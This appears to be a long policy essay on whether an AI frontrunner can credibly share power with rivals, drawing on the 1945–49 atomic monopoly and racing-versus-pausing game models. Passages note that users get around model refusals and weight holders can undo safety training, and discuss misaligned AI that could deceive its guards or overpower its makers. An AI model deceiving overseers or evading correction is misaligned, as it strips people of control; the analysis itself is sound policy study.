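The *type shift problem* is that the frontrunner may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive leader, or the current leader may want more as more becomes possible. A rival may therefore be right to trust the present government and still fear the next one.

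Patell and Guest derive a limit on how much of this risk a rival should accept. Let c be the harm a preventive war would do to the rival, V the harm it would suffer from being trampled, and p the probability it assigns to a restrained frontrunner turning aggressive. The expected harm from waiting is pV, so the rival should attack when p is greater than c/V. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, a probability above 10% is enough. An American president's promise would have to survive several elections, so the rival could easily put the probability higher than that.

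### What a broken promise would have to cost

A promise is easier to believe when it exposes the frontrunner to some loss. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of loss, which differ in when they occur and whether the frontrunner can avoid them by keeping its word.

Suppose the frontrunner would lose 10 points in a preventive war. If it avoids the war, an aggressive frontrunner would gain 50 points by dominating its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. To reassure the rival, the frontrunner attaches a loss of 55 points to its promise.

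| Kind of cost | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if an aggressive frontrunner breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk: paid now, whatever happens | −55 | −5 |
| Installment: paid later, whatever happens | −55 | −5 |
| Tying hands: paid later, only if it breaks the promise | 0 | −5 |
| Reducible: paid now, recovered if it keeps the promise | 0 | −5 |

Sunk and installment costs don't make a promise to share more believable, because aggressive states gain more than restrained ones from avoiding an early attack and so will always accept at least as high a cost to look harmless. For example, an aggressive frontrunner would rather bear a sunk cost of 55 and then dominate its rival, for a payoff of −5, than face a preventive war, for a payoff of −10. A sunk cost above 60 would deter it, but a restrained frontrunner would choose war over any sunk cost above 10.

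Tying hands and reducible costs do change behaviour, because they make even an aggressive frontrunner better off keeping its promise. The rival still doesn't learn whether the frontrunner is aggressive, but it no longer needs to know. For this to work, though, the frontrunner must lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from trampling, and a decisive lead might make that gain enormous.

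Governments usually commit themselves by making public promises, since a leader who breaks one may lose support at home and trust abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that these penalties would be enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. It would still give up being admired if it ruled as a tyrant, but that loss is probably too small to make its promise credible.

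Congress could also pass a law that makes a surprise attack harder to order, but its wording would matter. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A law worded that way might not cover an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Secret operations would be even harder to control, because the president can limit knowledge of them to a few members of Congress.

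### Rules written into AI systems

The frontrunner could instead try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for it, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their own government asks.

Developers already write model specifications, which set out how they want a system to behave, and could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to them. Delaney thinks a superintelligence unwilling to help its own country disempower others would strongly counteract a decisive strategic advantage.

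Current methods can't provide such a guarantee. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but users have often found ways around the refusals. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of this training. A government that controlled the model could do so in secret.

An AI system that reliably refused to attack other countries might not be enough either. The system could help with ordinary research in physics or biology, and the government could then use the results to make a weapon without the system's help. A rule strict enough to prevent this would block a lot of useful science. The system could also help build a successor without the rule.

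To prevent that, developers would have to make the rule survive through every later generation. This could be dangerous, because developers rely on being able to correct a *misaligned* AI system, meaning one that pursues aims they didn't intend. They couldn't correct it if they had made its aims permanent. The same technique could also make a bad government's principles permanent.

Limits built into chips might be harder to remove than those added through training. But they could take several more years to develop, and they would have the same difficulty with research that has both peaceful and military uses.

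Rules in AI systems could still do some good, even if they can't guarantee that a government keeps its promise. If a government had to announce changes to its models' specifications, and outside auditors would notice a secret change, breaking the promise would be slower and more embarrassing. This would tie the government's hands slightly, which might matter to a government that was undecided, but probably not to one determined to dominate.

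Delaney also suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties. This would help with doubts about the present government but not with the type shift problem, since a leader can honestly intend to keep a promise that the next leader will break.

### Chips held as a hostage

In an *escrow*, a third party holds something valuable until its owner has kept a promise. The United States could put money or other assets in escrow and lose them if it overrode a rival's interests. The table lists this as a reducible cost.

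If the holder gave the assets back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the assets to avoid this. The United States could keep many of them in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, so it would never need them back. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

A deposit of chips held abroad seems better than a deposit of money, because the chips would stay useful and might be worth more as AI improved. But it would work only if losing the chips outweighed everything the United States could gain by breaking its word. If the United States kept enough chips at home to dominate its rivals, it might accept losing the others. It might also use its military lead to take the chips back. The host could reduce that risk by preparing to destroy them at the first sign of an attack,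 which would force the United States to strike two countries at once.

Whether the laggard can believe the promise also depends on who hosts the chips. The laggard might doubt that a host friendly with the United States would ever destroy them, but if the host were friendly with the laggard, the chips might help the laggard catch up.

Escrow may be easier for a company to arrange than for a state, because courts can enforce the company's contracts. But a foreign government would still have to trust the courts in the frontrunner's home country.

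Patell and Guest also consider penalties that don't need a host. An automatic switch could cut the power to military data centres if sensors detected an attack by their owner. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return under it unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm could disarm an innocent country, and its enemies would have a strong reason to cause one.

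If weapons worked only in response to an attack, their owner might still use them first by faking one. A weapon that switched itself off inside a rival's airspace would be harder to misuse, since it would only have to detect its location. Rivals would still worry about the weapons that had no such limit.

### Checking whether a rival keeps its word

All of these measures depend on verification. A laggard would need to know that the frontrunner's known AI systems couldn't or wouldn't help to trample it, and that the frontrunner had no dangerous secret systems.

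Tools for inspecting a known system are still immature, and an inspector would also have to confirm that nobody altered the system afterward. Ruling out secret systems is harder, because the inspector has to show that something doesn't exist. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, which the government would probably find very intrusive.

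Inspection can also increase the frontrunner's fear of being overtaken, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a model may learn something about how to build one. The frontrunner might reasonably refuse inspection until there is a reliable way to show a rival that its systems are safe without revealing how they work. Counting chips seems a better place to start because it reveals less about the models, though a count alone can't show what the chips are doing.

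### When dominance is doubtful

Patell and Guest think that no combination of these measures would fully reassure the United States' rivals if everyone knew that it would soon be able to dominate the world and would want to. But rivals are unlikely to be certain of either. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to dominate them.

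These doubts reduce what a promise has to achieve. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that a dominant United States would want to trample it. A promise would then only have to lower the risk from 30% to 10%.

- If American dominance is certain, the rival sees a 30% chance of being trampled. To prevent an attack, the United States has to bring this down to 10%.
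- If the rival thinks dominance is only 50% likely, the chance is 15%. The United States now has to convince it that the chance of a dominant America trampling it is 20% instead of 30%.
- If the rival thinks dominance is 25% likely, the chance is already down to 7.5%, and it won't attack even without a promise.

Several weak measures together might produce the drop from 30% to 20%. They also wouldn't have to work forever if the rival expected to catch up later. So restraint is a fairly sensible policy for a frontrunner to begin while its rivals are still unsure.

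Unfortunately, the same measures would matter most once those doubts had disappeared. If a frontrunner waited until its lead was obvious, it would have to convince others when they were most suspicious and it had the least reason to keep its promises. Starting early is also risky, because special rules for new AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were coming.

Restraint is also much less than power-sharing. A rival that sees a 7.5% chance of being trampled may not attack, but it has no reason to believe a promise of 42% of every future prize.

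### What the United States and China promised in autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, made some promises to each other in the autumn of 2026. Before their September summit ended, *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that President Xi was urging AI safeguards at the White House while President Trump resisted curbs. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

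The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said neither side would launch a major military operation without a human involved.

It is hard to see what would hold either government to this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how it will work. Bessent mentioned no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. An outsider who saw a missile launch couldn't easily tell whether an officer had decided to fire or had only approved a machine's choice a second before.

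The promise may well hold for now, because both governments have their own reasons to want people in charge of their weapons. For the same reason, it is a poor test of whether they would keep a promise that went against their interests. A better test would come if one side found it could win a battle by leaving people out of the decision.

Neither government gave the other any power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the agreement on military AI was unrelated to this competition. The United States was thus willing to accept China's word about who would launch an attack, but not about what it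 would do with better chips.

Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as mostly uninformative, since a government gives up nothing by making them. They see some value in regular meetings, which give each side a little evidence about the other's aims and a place to negotiate stronger commitments. The incident channel could become useful in this way, particularly if officials used it to admit embarrassing failures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they agreed to let each other's inspectors count the chips in even one large data centre, that would be better evidence of a binding commitment than anything they announced in the autumn.

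## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, which some of its officials called "the winning weapon". This is the one modern case in which only one state had a weapon that it thought might be decisive. For the first 16 months, American officials argued with each other, and then with the Soviet Union, about whether to give the bomb up.

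The United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, so it did not flatly refuse to share power. But it would have kept its bombs until every other country had accepted controls, and the Soviet Union rejected the offer.

### Stimson's memorandum

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind about sharing the bomb during the summer of 1945. In a July paper in the State Department records, he doubted that the United States could safely share it before the Soviet Union reformed at home. By September he thought that demanding such reforms would only cause resentment. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he urged the president to approach Moscow directly and soon.

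Stimson guessed that the Soviets would need between four and 20 years to build a bomb, but he cared more about whether they would be willing partners by then. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder on their own. He admitted that his approach meant gambling on the Soviets' good faith and might give them a bomb slightly sooner, but he thought an embittered arms race was the greater risk.

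Stimson suggested that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stop making atomic bombs. The United States would lock up the ones it had, and nobody would use one in war unless all three governments agreed. This would have shared power, since Moscow could have vetoed American use of the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written partly for its lessons about AI, criticise Stimson's proposal for a simple covenant because it lacked safeguards and punishments.

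Truman put the matter to his cabinet on 21 September. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said there was no secret to give away, because the secret would give itself away. Seven people said they agreed with him, though one wanted to wait six months, and three wanted to keep the secret. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. Truman said he was thinking of exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge. Some at the meeting thought Stimson wanted to hand over the bomb itself, so the count probably overstates how much they agreed.

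James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, doubted that any agreement could be verified. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he pointed out that American representatives already had trouble traveling within Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected inspectors to have much more trouble in the Soviet Union. He became more cooperative after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Stimson had advised against this kind of forum because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a debate among many small nations seriously.

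### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee passed the job to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

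The consultants first considered a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so a country could do nearly all the work of making a bomb legally. The Acheson–Lilienthal report estimates that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people as well as machines, and they couldn't look for a method they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

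The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still carry out safe work such as medical research. Inspectors would not have to guess why a government had a uranium plant, because merely having one would break the rules.

The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country would be left with all of them. This was a fairly clever answer to the commitment problem, since it reduced what any country could gain by breaking the agreement. But the United States would have lost most of its lead. The American negotiator later estimated that a country that seized one of these plants could have a bomb within 12 months, while a country starting from nothing might need several years.

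The report also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element. The consultants thought this would make the fuel much harder to use in a bomb, but other scientists soon criticised the idea, correctly, as impractical.

Acheson's committee stressed that the plan would not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start or on any fixed date. The United States would reveal information in stages, and the committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, signed the committee's letter recommending the plan. He had told the Senate to expect a monopoly of 15 to 20 years. Even someone who expected such a long lead could support sharing control, at least on paper and if the United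 States gave up its bombs last.

### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made the plan tougher.

In the speech reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators of the proposed treaty, and insisted that no great power could use its United Nations veto to escape it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto didn't matter, because if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, other countries could go to war even if it vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was vital, which left him little room to drop the demand.

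The order of the steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would survey the world's uranium early on, and the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system of control was working. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium deposits, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. A survey could also have shown American bombers where to strike. The consultants' plan had also begun with raw materials and left the bombs until last, so Baruch wasn't solely to blame.

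Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building some.

Each side was asking the other to weaken itself first. If the Soviets revealed their uranium and the Americans then walked away, the Soviets couldn't make the information secret again. The Americans would have given up their lead for nothing if they destroyed their bombs while the Soviets kept working on one.

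The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. A scientist in the Soviet delegation had warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. Holloway doesn't think the change shows that Stalin wanted a deal, because Stalin also had reason to make the Soviet alternative look sensible.

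The U.N. commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

### Guessing how long the monopoly would last

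Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. The table adds an early forecast by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, and one from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until another country had the bomb | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years at most | 1947–48 |
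| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Szilard (physicist) | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably nearer 20 | 1960–65 |
| Bethe and Seitz (physicists) | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably five years, at least two | 1953 |

The scientists generally came closer than Groves, but most of them also overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, and some were as wrong as he was. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets still had no bomb in 1970.

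Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone, and they seem to have misled him. One was that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. This control slowed the Soviets down, but uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. Groves had also asked American industrialists about Soviet factories. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes a DuPont official who said Soviet mechanics let machinery "pound itself to death". But DuPont's president thought the Soviets might build a plutonium works in as little as four or five years if they already had the basic plans, and Soviet spies were supplying that kind of information. Gordin finds that Groves knew the most about the spying but seems not to have allowed for it.

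Groves was right that industry would be the main obstacle. But he estimated how quickly the Soviet economy could build a bomb under normal conditions, and didn't foresee that a frightened Stalin would force the project through however much Soviet civilians suffered.

The physicists' better record may also be partly luck. Gordin points out that "five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile, and that people kept saying "five years" as time passed. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated their estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb three days before Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested one.

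### Why the two sides didn't agree

Overconfidence made Americans less eager for a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many officials expected a long monopoly and thought they could stay ahead even after it ended, so an arms race didn't frighten them much. But the United States wouldn't necessarily have made a better offer if its forecasts had been more accurate, because someone who expected a Soviet bomb in 1949 could have concluded that it should either compromise or attack quickly.

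Domestic politics explains why Truman picked Baruch, and partly why Baruch fought so hard over the veto, but not why the two sides couldn't agree on whether American disarmament or international inspection should come first. Byrnes had raised the difficulty of inspection months before Baruch's appointment.

The evidence for distrust is stronger, and comes from both sides. Americans didn't trust a ban they couldn't verify. Soviet officials expected the United States to control any international authority in practice, and feared that inspections would help it plan an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have been thorough enough to satisfy Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

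The United States also needed the bomb to offset the large Soviet army that remained in Europe while American soldiers went home. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, gives this as the reason the United States wouldn't surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Equal disarmament in atomic weapons would have left the Soviets stronger on land.

It is also quite possible that no American offer would have worked. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either, so even this account of Soviet unwillingness includes some distrust of the United States.

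Historians disagree about several of these points. Zaidi and Dafoe mostly follow Gregg Herken, who stresses Baruch's vanity and his wish to protect American interests, but they also cite Shane Maddock's view that the plan was an obvious propaganda ploy. Katherine Sibley argues that the discovery of Soviet spying undermined American trust, while Herken doubts that it had much effect. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

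Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. That seems right, though historians have much better records of American decisions than of Soviet ones, which probably makes American mistakes look more important than they were. Distrust and Soviet unwillingness seem to have been the main obstacles, and overconfidence a lesser one. Nobody can rule out that Stimson's direct approach would have done better, because the United States never tried it in the form he proposed.

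### Why the United States didn't dictate terms

While only the United States had atomic weapons, its leaders could have threatened to use them unless the Soviets submitted, and some people urged them to. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in 1949 that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals favoured using force to stop the Soviets getting the bomb.

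So, at least for a time, did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom people knew as a pacifist. Russell called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe also quote someone who heard him speak and remembered him going further. In this listener's account, Russell argued that:

1. The Soviet Union would soon have the bomb.
2. History showed that the two superpowers would then fight sooner or later.
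3. That war would be far worse than either world war.
4. The United States should therefore attack before the Soviets had the bomb, because afterwards it would be too late.

The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. As with a laggard's preventive attack, the later war has to be likely enough to justify the harm of attacking now, and the attack has to prevent it. Russell treated the later war as practically certain. The superpowers never fought it, which counts against that certainty but doesn't show that the chance was small, since they may have been lucky. A threat, unlike an attack, does little harm if the other side gives in, but whoever makes it must be ready to carry it out.

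The United States wasn't ready to fight an atomic war. In January 1946, military planners assumed that they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned how few there were. The bombs were hard to assemble and deliver, and planners didn't know where many of the targets were. The United States had another reason to be wary of negotiating seriously over atomic weapons, because doing so might have revealed the shortage.

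Meanwhile, the Soviet army still had 175 divisions. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that in a general war it would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Millions of Soviets would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries and tens of thousands of American soldiers. Most of the dead would not have been American, but American leaders couldn't take such a war lightly, because they would have lost the Europe they wanted to protect.

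The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack would betray American principles, and many hoped to contain the Soviets through alliances and economic aid. Overconfidence also helped keep the peace, because officials who thought a Soviet bomb was many years away saw no need to hurry. Public support for a preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly was over.

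The American lead never met the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could destroy some cities but couldn't get its way against the Soviet Union, and it kept its monopoly for only four years. The case is therefore better evidence of how a frontrunner behaves when it *might* have a decisive lead than of how it would behave if it did.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

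Parts of this history apply fairly well to AI. Two rivals would still have to decide who gives something up first, and inspection thorough enough to reassure one could still expose the other. Gordin sees the same difficulty in forecasting, except that companies now keep the secrets that governments kept then. People still hope for a technical way to separate safe uses from dangerous ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a bit like denaturing uranium, because someone who has the model or the uranium can often undo the change.

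One large difference from the atomic case is that private companies build most advanced AI. Truman could offer to stop making bombs because his government made all of them. A president who offered to stop training AI models would first have to get American companies to stop, and those companies would lose income, whereas nobody was earning income from atomic energy in 1946.

AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Groves told the public in 1948 that the Soviets would need a decade even with complete blueprints, and that the drawings for the uranium works in Tennessee alone weighed more than 230 tons. He was wrong about the decade, but the Soviets did have to build an industry. A laggard that stole a finished model would need only enough chips to run it. Controlling chips might slow it down, as controlling uranium slowed the Soviets, and could work for longer, because making advanced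 chips is harder than finding uranium, a common metal. But a frontrunner that relied on its rivals' industrial weakness could lose its lead in a day if a rival with enough chips stole its model.

AI may also change too fast for talks like those of 1946. AI models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test about eight months after first beating an easier one. The talks over the bomb took longer than that, but the bomb changed little while they went on. An AI agreement that took 16 months to negotiate might cover the wrong systems by the time it was finished.

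Coming second may also be worse in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, so a laggard can become reasonably safe without catching up. They see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The rivals of an AI frontrunner might therefore have more to fear than Stalin did, and they would have less evidence of its progress. The United States detected the Soviet test within weeks, but a company can train a powerful model without an explosion for others to detect.

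The bomb also had no aims of its own. It could go off by accident, but it couldn't deceive its guards or work against them, and an American president who kept it knew that he would decide whether to use it. An AI frontrunner can't be sure of that, because its system might be misaligned, and sole possession wouldn't protect against this.

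## Sharing as insurance against misaligned AI

In most of the calculations so far, a frontrunner that beats its rivals keeps what it wins. That may be wrong for AI, because a system strong enough to overpower every rival might also overpower the people who built it. A frontrunner that takes this danger seriously has a selfish reason to share power. It would give up part of what it expects to win in return for a smaller chance of losing everything, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance. (The comparison is loose, since fire insurance pays out after a fire, whereas sharing mostly makes the fire less likely.)

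### Winning with an AI that nobody controls

A decisive strategic advantage belongs to whoever controls the AI that provides it. If the AI is misaligned and its developers can't correct it, they don't have the advantage, even if the AI has defeated all their rivals.

Katzke and Futerman make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. People who want to race assume that the winner's AI could defeat a great power's military. An uncontrolled system with that ability would also threaten its maker's survival. The lead would have to open up very quickly, or rivals would keep pace or intervene. That speed would leave developers little time to find out whether their control methods still worked on a much stronger system. So the more decisive a frontrunner expects its lead to be, the more it should worry about losing control.

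In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research and so improves faster and faster. A frontrunner might count on one to make a short lead decisive. But such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no human ended up in control.

This won't persuade anyone who thinks control would be easy even at high speed. But it does show that a frontrunner who expects an AI powerful enough to conquer the world can't also assume that losing control of it would be a minor accident.

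### What sharing might buy

Sharing could give developers more time for safety work. A laggard races partly because it expects to get little or nothing if it loses. If it is sure of a share, it has less reason to cut corners, and the frontrunner can slow down with less fear of being overtaken. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous system is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

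Some safety research needs the most capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, so delaying those systems would also delay the research. That seems a good reason to slow down near the dangerous level of capability rather than far below it.

Sharing power could also give the frontrunner independent checks on its systems. The people who built a model may want to believe it is safe, while a rival's inspectors would have a strong reason to look for faults. The inspectors would also have a reason to invent faults if that would delay the frontrunner, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what counts as a fault.

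Finally, a deal could reduce the frontrunner's loss if another actor's AI prevails. A frontrunner with a 0.9 chance of winning still has a 0.1 chance of losing, and might want a promise from the eventual winner. This is the weakest of these benefits, because the winner might break its promise, and if the winner's own AI is misaligned, nobody will be left to keep it. Giving the laggard good safety techniques would protect the frontrunner better by making such misalignment less likely.

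### How much the insurance is worth

Suppose the frontrunner has a 90% chance of beating the laggard if they race and no catastrophe happens. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if they race and 3% if they share power. Victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and racing has no other downside.

1. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as defeat, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765.
2. A deal that gives the frontrunner a share s is worth 0.97 × s.
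3. The frontrunner should therefore accept any share above 0.765 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.79.
4. If a catastrophe is instead a loss equal to the prize, it counts as −1. Racing is then worth 0.765 − 0.15 = 0.615, and the deal is worth 0.97s − 0.03.
5. The frontrunner should now accept any share above about 0.66.

Without any risk of catastrophe, the frontrunner would have insisted on 0.90 of the prize. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.11 of the prize for the lower risk if catastrophe is as bad as defeat, and as much as 0.24 if catastrophe is worse.

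People disagree about how much worse human extinction is than falling under a rival's power. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a state that cares only about its own survival may rank the two as equally bad, which fits the figure of zero. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A frontrunner that counts a catastrophe as a loss six times the size of the prize should accept a share of only 5%.

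The laggard also wants to avoid a catastrophe. If catastrophe is valued at 0, the laggard needs a share of about 0.09 to accept a deal, so the bargaining range for the frontrunner's share is 0.79 to 0.91. If catastrophe is valued at −1, the laggard would accept a deal that gives it nothing, because that deal is worth −0.03 to it and racing is worth −0.065. Fear of misaligned AI therefore makes a deal easier to reach, but doesn't by itself require the frontrunner to share generously.

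That assumes the laggard must choose between a deal and a race in which both sides rush. The laggard might do better if the frontrunner slowed down while the laggard kept going.

### When the frontrunner pauses and the laggard doesn't

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case with a model derived from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016).

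*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the 2016 model, in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team with a capability of 0.9 could choose a safety level of almost 0.4 and still beat a team with a capability of 0.5 that took no precautions. Each team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

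Roussel and colleagues reduce this to two states that each either pause or race. They also allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing. Four variables determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to a safe victory, which is worth 1.
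- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the stronger side wins.

A state that pauses takes no risk with its own AI. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both states. If both race, the winner takes everything, and the frontrunner has a 0.9 chance of winning, then racing is worth 0.765 − 0.15C to the frontrunner, as in the worked example.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. These are opinions about advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the danger a pause would remove.

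The model has four outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The table applies the formulas to a frontrunner with a 0.9 chance of winning, assuming the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale).

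| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Frontrunner | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.97 | Races | Races | Preemption |
| 0.97 to 3.66 | Pauses | Races | Subversion |
| Above 3.66 | Pauses | Pauses | Safe Harmony |

The frontrunner pauses sooner because it has more to lose from a catastrophe and its lead gives it room to slow down. "Trust" appears when the two sides are evenly matched and C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, but not at these odds.

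In a case of Subversion where C is 2, the frontrunner pauses even though this lowers its chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.67, because pausing also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. Pausing is worth about 0.57 to the frontrunner, compared with 0.47 for racing. The laggard gets 0.18 by racing and would get only 0.10 by pausing.

Roussel and colleagues don't let the frontrunner offer the laggard anything, but judging from their numbers, it probably should. If it guaranteed the laggard a share of 0.20 in return for pausing, the laggard would do better than by racing, and the frontrunner would keep 0.80 instead of the 0.57 it could expect by pausing alone. The frontrunner would therefore benefit from this deal even if it cared only about its own share.

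The model may make pausing look better than it is. In the model, a pause removes all risk, yet one side still eventually wins, so "pausing" resembles very careful development more than a ban. Each state also chooses only once, and its choice doesn't affect how fast the other can go. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If so, an American pause would also slow China, and Subversion would be less of a danger.

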